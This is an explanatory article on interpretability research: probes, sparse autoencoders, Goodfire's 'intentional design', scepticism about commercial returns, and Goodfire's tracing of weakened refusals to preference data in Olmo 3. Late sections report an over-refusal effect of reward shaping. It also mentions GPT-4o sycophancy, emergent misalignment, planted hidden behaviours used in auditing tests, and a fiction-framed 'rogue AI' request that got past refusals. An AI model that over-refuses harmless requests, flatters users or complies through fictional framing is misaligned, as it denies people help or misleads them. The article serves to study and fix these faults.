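# Interpretability research as a tool for debugging and improving AI models

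## What interpretability is and how a model is built

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Nobody writes the rules it follows. They arise in training, where an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the model's units whenever it makes a mistake (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Engineers call these strengths weights, and a large model has billions of them. Even its developers cannot tell from the weights why the finished model works, or why it fails on a particular question.

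Much of the research into this problem has been basic science or has aimed at safety, but some companies and researchers now also argue that it will pay for itself. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 200 practically oriented papers and sorts the uses into alignment (getting a model to behave as intended), capability and efficiency. To judge whether any of these uses is worthwhile, one needs to know roughly what researchers find inside a model and at what stage of building it they can act on what they find.

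### From text to activations

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, from a table it learned in training. This list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it.

A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. In "the river burst its bank", it can carry something from "river" over to "bank", so that the numbers at "bank" come to stand for the edge of a river and not for a lender. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Researchers often compare it to a memory: it detects a pattern in the numbers and adds what the model has learned to associate with that pattern. If x is the list of numbers that enters a layer, the arithmetic (leaving out some rescaling) is

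x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. The numbers at the final position are a sum of contributions from all the earlier parts of the model. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this is useful to researchers because they can ask how much each part contributed.

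Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with the input, so they are the natural place to look for what the model is doing with a particular text.

A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as "this claim is uncertain". Networks represent more concepts than they have units, which is called superposition, by spreading each concept over many units. A single unit may therefore respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for a direction rather than a single unit. A direction is a fixed combination of so much of the first unit's activation, so much of the second's, and so on. The idea that concepts take this form is called the linear representation hypothesis. It has a good deal of experimental support but has not been proven.

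### Probes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model is uncertain about the claim it is making. A probe is a small classifier trained to read that one concept from the activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

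The squeezing function σ is the sigmoid. Take a toy model with three activations, x = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and a probe with weights w = (1.5, 0.5, −2.0) and b = −0.5. The sum is 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.0, which the sigmoid turns into a score of about 0.73. For another input, with activations (0.2, 1.0, 1.0), the sum is −1.7 and the score is about 0.15. A developer who sets the threshold at 0.5 would treat the first claim as uncertain and the second as confident. A real probe uses thousands of activations, and the simplest design averages the weighted sums over all the tokens of a text.

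The probe's weights come from labelled examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran labelled texts through the model and saved the activations from a layer near the middle. They then adjusted the probe, leaving the model unchanged, until the probe's scores fitted the labels as closely as possible. They trace the linear probe to Alain and Bengio (2016). The probe is commercially attractive because it costs little to run. The model has to compute its activations anyway, and the probe adds only a little arithmetic, whereas a second language model of similar ability that reads every conversation could double the running cost.

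However, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two known reasons why a high score on test examples can mislead. First, a probe can do well by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers also train it on random labels for the same words and check that it does much worse. Second, the model may not use a concept even when a probe can read it. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by deleting the direction that a probe had found and measuring how much the model's performance changed. Developers who want to change the model's behaviour need this second check, because altering a pattern that the model doesn't use will do nothing, but those who only want a warning when the model is uncertain can skip it.

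### Sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, a developer must already have a concept in mind. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are for the case where nobody knows what to look for. An SAE is a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds everything up into a reconstruction, x̂. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, and the basic quantity that such training tries to make small is

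loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features in use)

The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The sparsity term adds a penalty λ for every feature with a non-zero strength. (Older designs penalise the sum of the strengths instead of the count, and *Follow the Features* (2026) gives the loss in that form.)

A small example shows the tradeoff between reconstruction error and sparsity. Suppose the model has two activations, x = (3.1, 4.0), and the dictionary holds three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using (1, 0) at strength 3.1 and (0, 1) at strength 4.0 rebuilds x perfectly but takes two features. Using (0.6, 0.8) alone at strength 5.06 gives about (3.04, 4.05), with a squared error of 0.0064. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.2 with two features and about 0.106 with one, so the one-feature description is better. If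 λ is 0.001, the two-feature description is better. Without a sparsity term, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, the network could reproduce its input without separating any meaningful features, and if the term is too strong, the network loses information.

The dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 range from about 16,000 to about a million features, with between 10 and 150 active at once. The features have no names, so people, or language models they use, have to look at the texts that activate a feature and guess the concept. McDougall and colleagues therefore call the learned directions "latents", to distinguish them from the concepts they are supposed to match. The volume of activations is also a problem, because an SAE works on one token at a time and even a short conversation can yield thousands to millions of them. Many of these, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*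 (2026), concern uninteresting things such as syntax.

SAEs also take a lot of computing power and storage. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computing power as it took to train Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion weights, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Its successor, released in December 2025, involved storing about 110 petabytes (Google DeepMind, 2025). By then, the interpretability team behind this work had already decided to give SAE research a lower priority. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still rates SAEs highly for discovering things nobody expected, but says that a researcher with a definite target does better to build a dataset for it, which in practice often means using a probe.

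A newer tool doesn't use a dictionary. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a language model describes an activation in ordinary English, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activation accurately. Anyone can read the descriptions, but some are false, and the tool generates hundreds of tokens for each activation.

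### How developers build a model, and where the internals come in

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published its data, intermediate versions and costs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the following stages in building the larger model, which has 32 billion weights.

**Pretraining** comes first and takes most of the time. The developer collects and cleans a very large body of text, and the model learns to predict the next token in it. Olmo 3 was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, followed by much shorter rounds on selected material such as mathematics, code and long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet an assistant. Knowledge of a model's internals can help developers design the network before pretraining and choose the training data. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and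 colleagues, 2026) points to influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a given result. In a 2025 robot-learning project, researchers used them to discard harmful demonstrations and achieved the best results then known with a third of the original data.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It begins with **supervised fine-tuning**, in which the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. *Follow the Features* uses SAE features to choose which of these examples to train on. **Preference training** then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Olmo 3's developers used direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The model may also pick up other traits that happen to distinguish the better answers, such as length or flattery. A developer could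 search the activations on both sets of answers for such differences before training.

In **reinforcement learning**, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from checking a mathematical result or running the code the model wrote. It could also use the output of a probe.

After **deployment**, when customers use the model, the weights normally stay fixed, but each request produces new activations. Developers can use a probe to check these activations for signs of misuse or error. They can also alter the activations while the model runs, which researchers call steering. Faults that appear only at this stage can originate in an earlier one. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English questions in other languages, and Anthropic used its natural language autoencoders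 to help find the training data responsible.

Retraining can be a cheap alternative to such investigation, judging by Olmo 3's costs. Building the model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, and post-training took only about nine of those days. A round of preference training with several different settings took about 18 hours on 64 chips per setting, so each setting cost at most about $2,300 at the same price. A team that suspects a batch of preference data can therefore often leave it out, train again and compare the results. Leading commercial models cost far more (Bengio and colleagues put development from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars), so a method that saves even one long training run is more valuable for them.

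### The test of paying for itself

White-box methods use a model's activations, weights or gradients (a gradient measures how much a result would change if one number inside the model changed slightly). Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, for example by rewording the prompt or having another model read the text. Only people who have the weights can use white-box methods, and for most leading models that means the company that made them. Ordinary fine-tuning fits this division poorly. It uses gradients to change the weights, but nobody needs to understand what is inside the model, so it belongs with the alternatives that interpretability has to outperform.

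Black-box tools can outperform interpretability tools. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers trained hidden behaviours into a set of models and gave an AI agent various tools for finding them. On one group of models, white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the best black-box tools, which had supporting software around them, raised it further.

A method pays for itself, then, if its gain over the best baseline, at equal cost, exceeds the cost of the interpretability work:

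(value with the method − value with the best baseline at the same running cost) > cost of the interpretability work

Suppose a probe prevents $100,000 worth of errors a year, and a second model with a well-written prompt and the same running budget prevents $80,000 worth. The probe's advantage is $20,000 a year. If the probe cost $5,000 to develop, it pays for itself within months, but if it depended on a $500,000 set of SAEs, it does not do so unless many other uses share that expense. Comparing the two at equal running budgets can also favour interpretability, because a second model on a probe's budget might check only a small fraction of the traffic.

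Orgad and colleagues argue for much the same standard, "marginal leverage gained over simpler methods", and complain that researchers too often compare interpretability methods only with each other. Google DeepMind's team advises starting with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and trying more complicated methods only if these fail. Probing and steering are themselves white-box methods, so an SAE may lose to a probe even where interpretability as a whole outperforms the alternatives. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research do not yet have decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives with little extra effort.

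## The claim that interpretability will pay for itself

Companies that sell interpretability expect it to outperform the alternatives by enough to cover its cost. They say that training a model is costly trial and error. They argue that the model's internals show what it is learning, so developers can use this knowledge to make precise corrections that customers will pay for. Tom McGrath, co-founder and chief scientist of the San Francisco start-up Goodfire, made this argument in February 2026 in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

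### From guess-and-check to "intentional design"

McGrath describes present training as guess-and-check. Developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the objective in a way they hope will help, and train again. They can use scaling laws to predict a model's overall error from its size and the amount of training data, which indicates roughly how capable it will be but little about its particular traits. Engineers would call this kind of training open-loop control, like a heater that runs on a timer whatever the temperature of the room. McGrath wants training to work more like a thermostat, with developers observing what the model is learning from each piece of data and correcting it during training. Goodfire calls this approach intentional design.

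McGrath expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, because the model has formed most of its internal structure by then. But trial and error is also cheapest at this stage. One setting of Olmo 3's preference training cost at most about $2,300, so intentional design can't save much computing power for a model of that size. A better reason for intentional design is that developers don't know what to test for. McGrath cites research by Owain Evans's group on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Developers can't retrain a model to fix such a fault until someone notices it. In reinforcement learning, they also can't read the data beforehand, because the model produces its answers during training.

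To show how internals could help, McGrath takes a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic, and it also makes the model talk like a pirate all the time. McGrath separates the two effects with an SAE. Training already computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to each activation. Goodfire compares this gradient with the direction of each SAE feature, weights the result by how active the feature is, and averages over the text:

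score of feature f = (1/T) × Σₜ a(f,t) × (d(f) · g(t))

T is the number of tokens, a(f,t) is the feature's strength at token t, d(f) is its direction and g(t) is the gradient at that token. The dot means multiplying d(f) and g(t) entry by entry and adding the results. If a text has two tokens, the pirate feature has strengths 3 and 1, and the dot products are 0.2 and 0.4, the score is (3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.5. A feature with a score near zero has little to do with what the model would learn from the text.

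Because a language model has labelled the features, a developer can read the scores as a list of lessons in the text. In McGrath's example, the list includes encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So", neither of which has much to do with arithmetic. If a user then complains about the pirate talk, software could match the complaint to the labelled features and leave that part out of the update. McGrath thinks this would let models learn from fewer examples, since a written comment carries much more information than a reward or a preference label. (A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit.)

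McGrath reports that subtracting the pirate directions from the gradient does not stop the model from learning pirate talk, because the training data still reward it and the model finds another way to represent it. Goodfire's principle is therefore "don't fight backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes gradients). Under this principle, developers should change what is easiest for the model to learn instead of trying to block what the data still reward. McGrath says that suitable algorithms exist and mentions several inspirations, such as gradient routing, which confines what a model learns from certain data to certain parts of the network. Goodfire's first demonstration on a practical problem used a probe's output as a reward to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

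McGrath concedes that developers don't need intentional design to deal with pirate talk. They could have a language model rewrite the solutions in plain English and train on those, or pair the plain versions with the pirate ones for preference training. Once a developer can name an unwanted trait, these methods will often be hard to beat. Intentional design looks more valuable for traits that nobody has named. It doesn't need new data for each trait, and McGrath imagines a language model using a written set of principles to review every update and choose which lessons to keep.

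For this to work, the tools must have a feature for each unwanted lesson and label it correctly, and both are in doubt. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, McGrath said that an SAE can represent the days of the week as seven unrelated features, so a correction made on a Monday example might not carry over to Tuesday. Features may also change meaning during training, which would make the tools out of date. According to McGrath's essay, current techniques can shape only fairly simple behaviours. In the interview, McGrath and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, agreed that developers probably shouldn't use them on the most advanced models yet.

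### Products, customers and investors

Goodfire's main product is Silico, a platform for training and debugging models that it launched in April 2026. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, Silico includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. It can check whether predictions rest on real patterns or on accidents of the dataset, look for signs of undertraining, and suggest changes to the data, objective or design. Silico is intended for customers who train or fine-tune their own models, and they must request access.

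In April 2025, Goodfire announced a $50 million Series A round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the other investors, in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026, the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in a round led by B Capital. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the second round, names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the biology research organisation Arc Institute as partners. Prima Mente, a health-care start-up with a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease, was one of the first customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

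The funding shows that investors expect customers to pay, but not that customers already do so on a large scale. The February announcement gives no sales figures. It also says that Goodfire works closely with a few selected partners, so some of them may be paying for scarce experts' help more than for software they could run themselves. That could be a good business, but it would be harder to expand than a software product.

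Guide Labs offers AI systems engineered to be interpretable from the start. It considers prompting and fine-tuning too unreliable for correcting mistakes, and argues that developers can't leave interpretability until after a model is trained. This approach avoids having to decipher a finished model, but the new model has to compete with ordinary ones on quality and price.

Gutenberg sells knowledge about users. In Gutenberg's *Interpretability as a new paradigm for data science*, software records which of a model's features become active as it reads text, such as a feature for offering sympathy. The company can then look for features that correlate with what users like. Baskerville, a demonstration on the same website, applies the idea to response rates. It pools the texts that contain a feature such as social proof (pointing out that other people have made the same choice) and compares their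 response rate with the overall rate of 6.7%. Environmental friendliness had a strong positive association with response rate. An LLM judge could tag the same texts for any theme that a marketer thought to list, so the features are worth paying for mainly if they reveal themes that nobody listed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, bases the commercial case more on explanation than on debugging. Amodei argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that businesses avoid AI for some financial and safety-critical work because they can't limit its mistakes, and that the law requires mortgage lending decisions to be explainable. Anthropic would therefore try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations. Amodei added that competitors who didn't want this should invest more in interpretability too.

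Amodei admits that a gap remains between theory and practical value. As a step towards closing it, Anthropic ran an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. An exercise like this doesn't test the mortgage case, where an explanation would have to satisfy a regulator well enough that a lender preferred a language model to a simpler statistical model whose decisions it can already explain.

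These advocates have money at stake. Anthropic sells AI models and has invested in Goodfire. Goodfire's April 2025 announcement quotes Amodei on why Anthropic invested. McGrath said in the interview that a lot depends on whether interpretability succeeds, including Goodfire itself.

### Doubts about the returns

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott call the returns of more than a decade of research "roughly nonexistent". Their target is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain behaviour through particular units and the connections between them. They go through five methods that raised hopes and then disappointed:

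- Feature visualisation generates images that strongly activate a unit in an image model. Many of the images are too strange to interpret, and many units respond to several unrelated things.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision. In a 2020 test the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values, so they could hardly have shown what the model had learned.
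- In the language model BERT, researchers found a neuron (a single unit) with an apparently clear meaning, which vanished when they tried a different set of texts.
- DeepMind researchers spent months finding the units behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The explanation worked less well after a slight change in the format of the task.
- SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

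Hendrycks and Hiscott think complexity explains these failures. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation must also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a good argument against hoping for a complete explanation of a large model. It is a weaker argument against using interpretability for debugging, since a developer who wants to know why a model has started to flatter its users can ignore most of what the model does.

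Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommend an alternative, representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns across many units without trying to trace every mechanism. They credit this method, which Hendrycks helped develop, with making models more honest and more resistant to attack. Because representation engineering is a white-box method closely related to probes and steering, their argument is much weaker against products that read or adjust one concept than against those that depend on detailed maps of a network.

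In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University disputes the claim that interpretability has led to few improvements, and lists several. With a new method for attributing an image model's decisions, Zeiler and Fergus found in 2013 what was then the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard test. The discovery of induction heads, attention components that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, led to better state space models, an alternative to attention. Potts also counts the informal study of how models represent word order, which helped engineers extend the length of text a model can handle. The strength of the list depends partly on whether such work counts as interpretability or ordinary engineering.

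Potts's main example of debugging supports the sceptics. OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, which is just the kind of fault that interpretability companies hope to fix. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and corrected it by changing the post-training and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). As far as is publicly known, nobody analysed the model's internals to do this. The concession is more telling because Potts wrote the essay for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic.

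Like Orgad and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper wants interpretability tools to be tested on real engineering tasks against every other tool that could do the job. Casper would accept evidence that a tool predicts how a model will handle new inputs, or that it lets someone control the model by editing it. Casper complains that researchers have too often relied on selected examples and toy problems instead. In May 2024 Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on SAEs would and wouldn't achieve. The paper fell short of Casper's expectations. In *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (2024), Casper praised its experiments but worried that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

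Another objection comes from the "bitter lesson" of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which is that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in researchers' knowledge. If interpretability means that people decide which concepts a model should use, larger models trained on more data should overtake models built that way. McGrath replies that Goodfire wants to spend more computation on backpropagation, the most general part of training, by having AI systems examine each update and select parts of it, rather than write human concepts into a network. Potts replies similarly, citing the work on word order as an example of analysis that helped models grow.

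McGrath's reply works only if AI systems do the interpreting, because people could never check every update to a large model. Even then, it shows only that intentional design is compatible with the bitter lesson. Developers could use the same computing power to train on more data or do more reinforcement learning, and McGrath's essay doesn't compare intentional design with either option.

### Whether anyone can understand a large model

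Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that models have parts that people can understand. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had earlier studied neurons at OpenAI, argued almost the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers had turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which they attributed to superposition. Cammarata argues that they misread the examples that had persuaded them.

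The most famous example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer had seemed interpretable, but Cammarata found that 99–100% of them were after improving the model's design while keeping its size and training data the same. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary checks suggest that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative values, counted separately) have one main job. Many apparent oddities arise because what a neuron detects grows gradually. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

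If Cammarata is right, interpretability could become much cheaper, because developers could often study neurons directly instead of training SAEs and storing petabytes of activations. Other researchers still start from the older view that neurons are mixtures of several features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), for example, studies how superposition can create misleading connections between features.

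Three researchers criticised Cammarata's essay soon after it appeared, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay makes the field look further along than it is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Hilton's figure can be roughly right even if most neurons have a clear function, because knowing what each one responds to doesn't explain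 how they produce an answer together.

Goodfire published more systematic evidence on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, the feed-forward part of each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero on each pass through the model. The loss, a measure of how far off the model's predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model relies mostly on a fairly small share of its neurons for any one token. But loss is an average over many texts, so a small rise could hide serious damage on rare inputs, which are the cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

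The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only these descriptions, a language model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires (becomes strongly active) from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored. These results are much stronger evidence than a hunch, but random text is an easy comparison, and all five authors work at Goodfire.

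*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), posted later that month, tested the sparsity result on 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each needed if loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which leaves more neurons to account for when explaining a single prediction. Goodfire's 7.8% figure also leaves out a shared expert that processes every token and that its researchers left intact. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

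The choice of texts could matter too, as it did for BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold up on gibberish, on attempts to trick the model, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. testingthewaters also suggests, as a simple baseline, that an explanation of a model's behaviour should tell a developer more than reading the prompt would.

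Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, have found some support for going back to neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons selected without any labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods. A developer who already has labelled examples would therefore usually do better to train a classifier for detection, but neurons could save money where labels are expensive or not yet collected.

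## Tracing bad behaviour to preference data in Olmo

In June 2026, Goodfire tested part of its case for intentional design on Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3. Dolci contains 259,922 pairs of answers, far more than its developers could read. They had filtered their post-training data for problems such as cut-off answers and unsafe chats, but each round of filtering removed at most about 1%, according to Ettinger and colleagues. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a model's internals to predict what it would learn from the pairs, then tried to stop it from learning the bad parts. Goodfire calls this predictive data debugging and is building it into Silico.

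### Direct preference optimisation

Preference training used to take two steps. Developers first trained a separate reward model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues replaced both steps with a single loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

The algebra, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, begins with the model that the older procedure is aiming for. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives each answer a probability of

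π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Solving for the reward gives β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The usual model of preferences says that a judge picks answer y⁺ over answer y⁻ with probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ is the same sigmoid that probes use. Both answers have the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and developers can train on the pairs directly:

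loss = −log σ(β × D), where D = log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))

At the start of training, the model is identical to π_ref, so D is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, D becomes log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 2, the sigmoid gives 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.06.

This formula does not include the reason one answer was better. If the better answers tend to contain more links, a model can therefore reduce its loss by adding links, whether or not they work.

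### Predicting what a model will learn

Although Dolci was made for Olmo, Bhalla and colleagues did most of the detailed work on Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Dolci's example answers and trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on its activations. Their main procedure then has five steps:

1. Run every prompt and both of its answers through the model, and record how often each feature is active in each answer.
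2. Group features that tend to be active in the same texts, because a single feature is often too narrow to match a behaviour. This produced 814 groups.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 subjects by the features in both answers, ignoring which answer was preferred. (Sorting by preference would build the result into the groups.)
4. For each subject and each group of features, measure how much more the features appear in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.
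5. Discard any result that points in opposite directions in two halves of the data, rank the rest, and show them to a developer with machine-written descriptions and the pairs responsible.

For the fourth step, suppose a group has ten features. If four appear only in the preferred answer and one only in the rejected answer, the pair scores (4 − 1) / 10 = 0.3. If the pairs on one subject average 0.3 and all other pairs average 0.05, the difference is 0.25, so the prediction is that training will strengthen those features on that subject. Subtracting the average for the other pairs matters because preferred answers may simply be longer, which gives every feature more chances to appear.

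To check the predictions, the researchers trained the model with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). A second version of the procedure starts from a type of prompt and identifies what the preferred answers to it have in common. Its R² was lower, at 0.58, partly because a typical group of prompts makes up only about 0.1% of the data.

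The impressive R² of 0.9 mostly reflects widespread traits such as formatting and tone. The same SAE also measured both the prediction and the outcome, on prompts from Dolci itself. Developers can already find widespread traits by comparing a few hundred answers from before and after training. They have more to gain from learning about rare and unexpected behaviours, and the weaker version found the ones in three of Goodfire's four case studies.

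Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* argues that a language model reading the preference pairs would have to guess what another model will learn from them, whereas features allow a direct measurement. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report a comparison of the two methods. The obvious baseline would be a language model that lists the differences between preferred and rejected answers, subject by subject.

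### Changing the data or the training

Once developers know what they want to prevent, Bhalla and colleagues offer them four options. They can filter out the responsible pairs or words. They can use inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, so that the model has less reason to adopt the trait when nobody asks for it. They can steer the model towards the trait during training, which has a similar effect, and stop steering afterwards. Or they can use reward shaping, which adds a term to the loss:

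loss = −log σ(β × D + λ × (s⁺ − s⁻))

Here s⁺ and s⁻ measure how strongly each answer expresses the trait, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Each pair's effect on the weights is proportional to σ(−(β × D + λ × (s⁺ − s⁻))). At the start of training D is 0, so without the λ term this factor is 0.5. If the preferred answer is so much more flattering that the λ term equals 2, the factor drops to about 0.12, and the model learns about a quarter as much from that pair. A negative λ strengthens the trait, which filtering can't do.

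Filtering and inoculation prompting don't have to involve the model's internals, because a developer who can describe the trait can search the text for it or write an inoculation prompt. The internals matter more for steering and for the scores in reward shaping, although an LLM judge could also supply those scores.

The researchers compared many versions of these methods on five formatting habits: bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. Reward shaping and removing the relevant words worked best, and usually reduced accuracy only slightly. But targeting one habit generally reduced the others too. SAE features affected the other habits less than linear probes did, probably because an SAE splits "style" into narrower features, but they also removed less of the targeted habit.

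### Weakened refusals

DPO on the Dolci preference dataset raised the models' scores on general tests but made them more likely to answer harmful requests. Many of the preference pairs responsible contained harmful requests presented as fiction. In one, the user asks a rogue AI in a world called "Cyberia" to find a dealer for an illicit substance. The preferred answer plays along, and the rejected answer refuses.

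Bhalla and colleagues computed a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. They used it to score every answer, then either dropped the 5% of preference pairs that most favoured compliance over refusal or used the scores for reward shaping. The table gives the share of harmful answers across several safety tests.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO without 5% of pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
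|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Both methods fixed the fault and kept nearly all of the gain in general ability. Tulu 3 used a different preference dataset, so the problem isn't specific to Dolci. The figures for the two small models are the best of several settings, so they slightly overstate how well the methods work. But on the two large models, the researchers tried only one setting each for filtering and reward shaping, and both methods still worked.

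Reward shaping made some models too cautious. Olmo 3 7B answered 90% of harmless requests before DPO and 98% after ordinary DPO, but only 80% after reward shaping. With filtering, it answered 93%. A company that loses customers when its assistant refuses reasonable requests might prefer filtering.

### What it costs to find the responsible pairs

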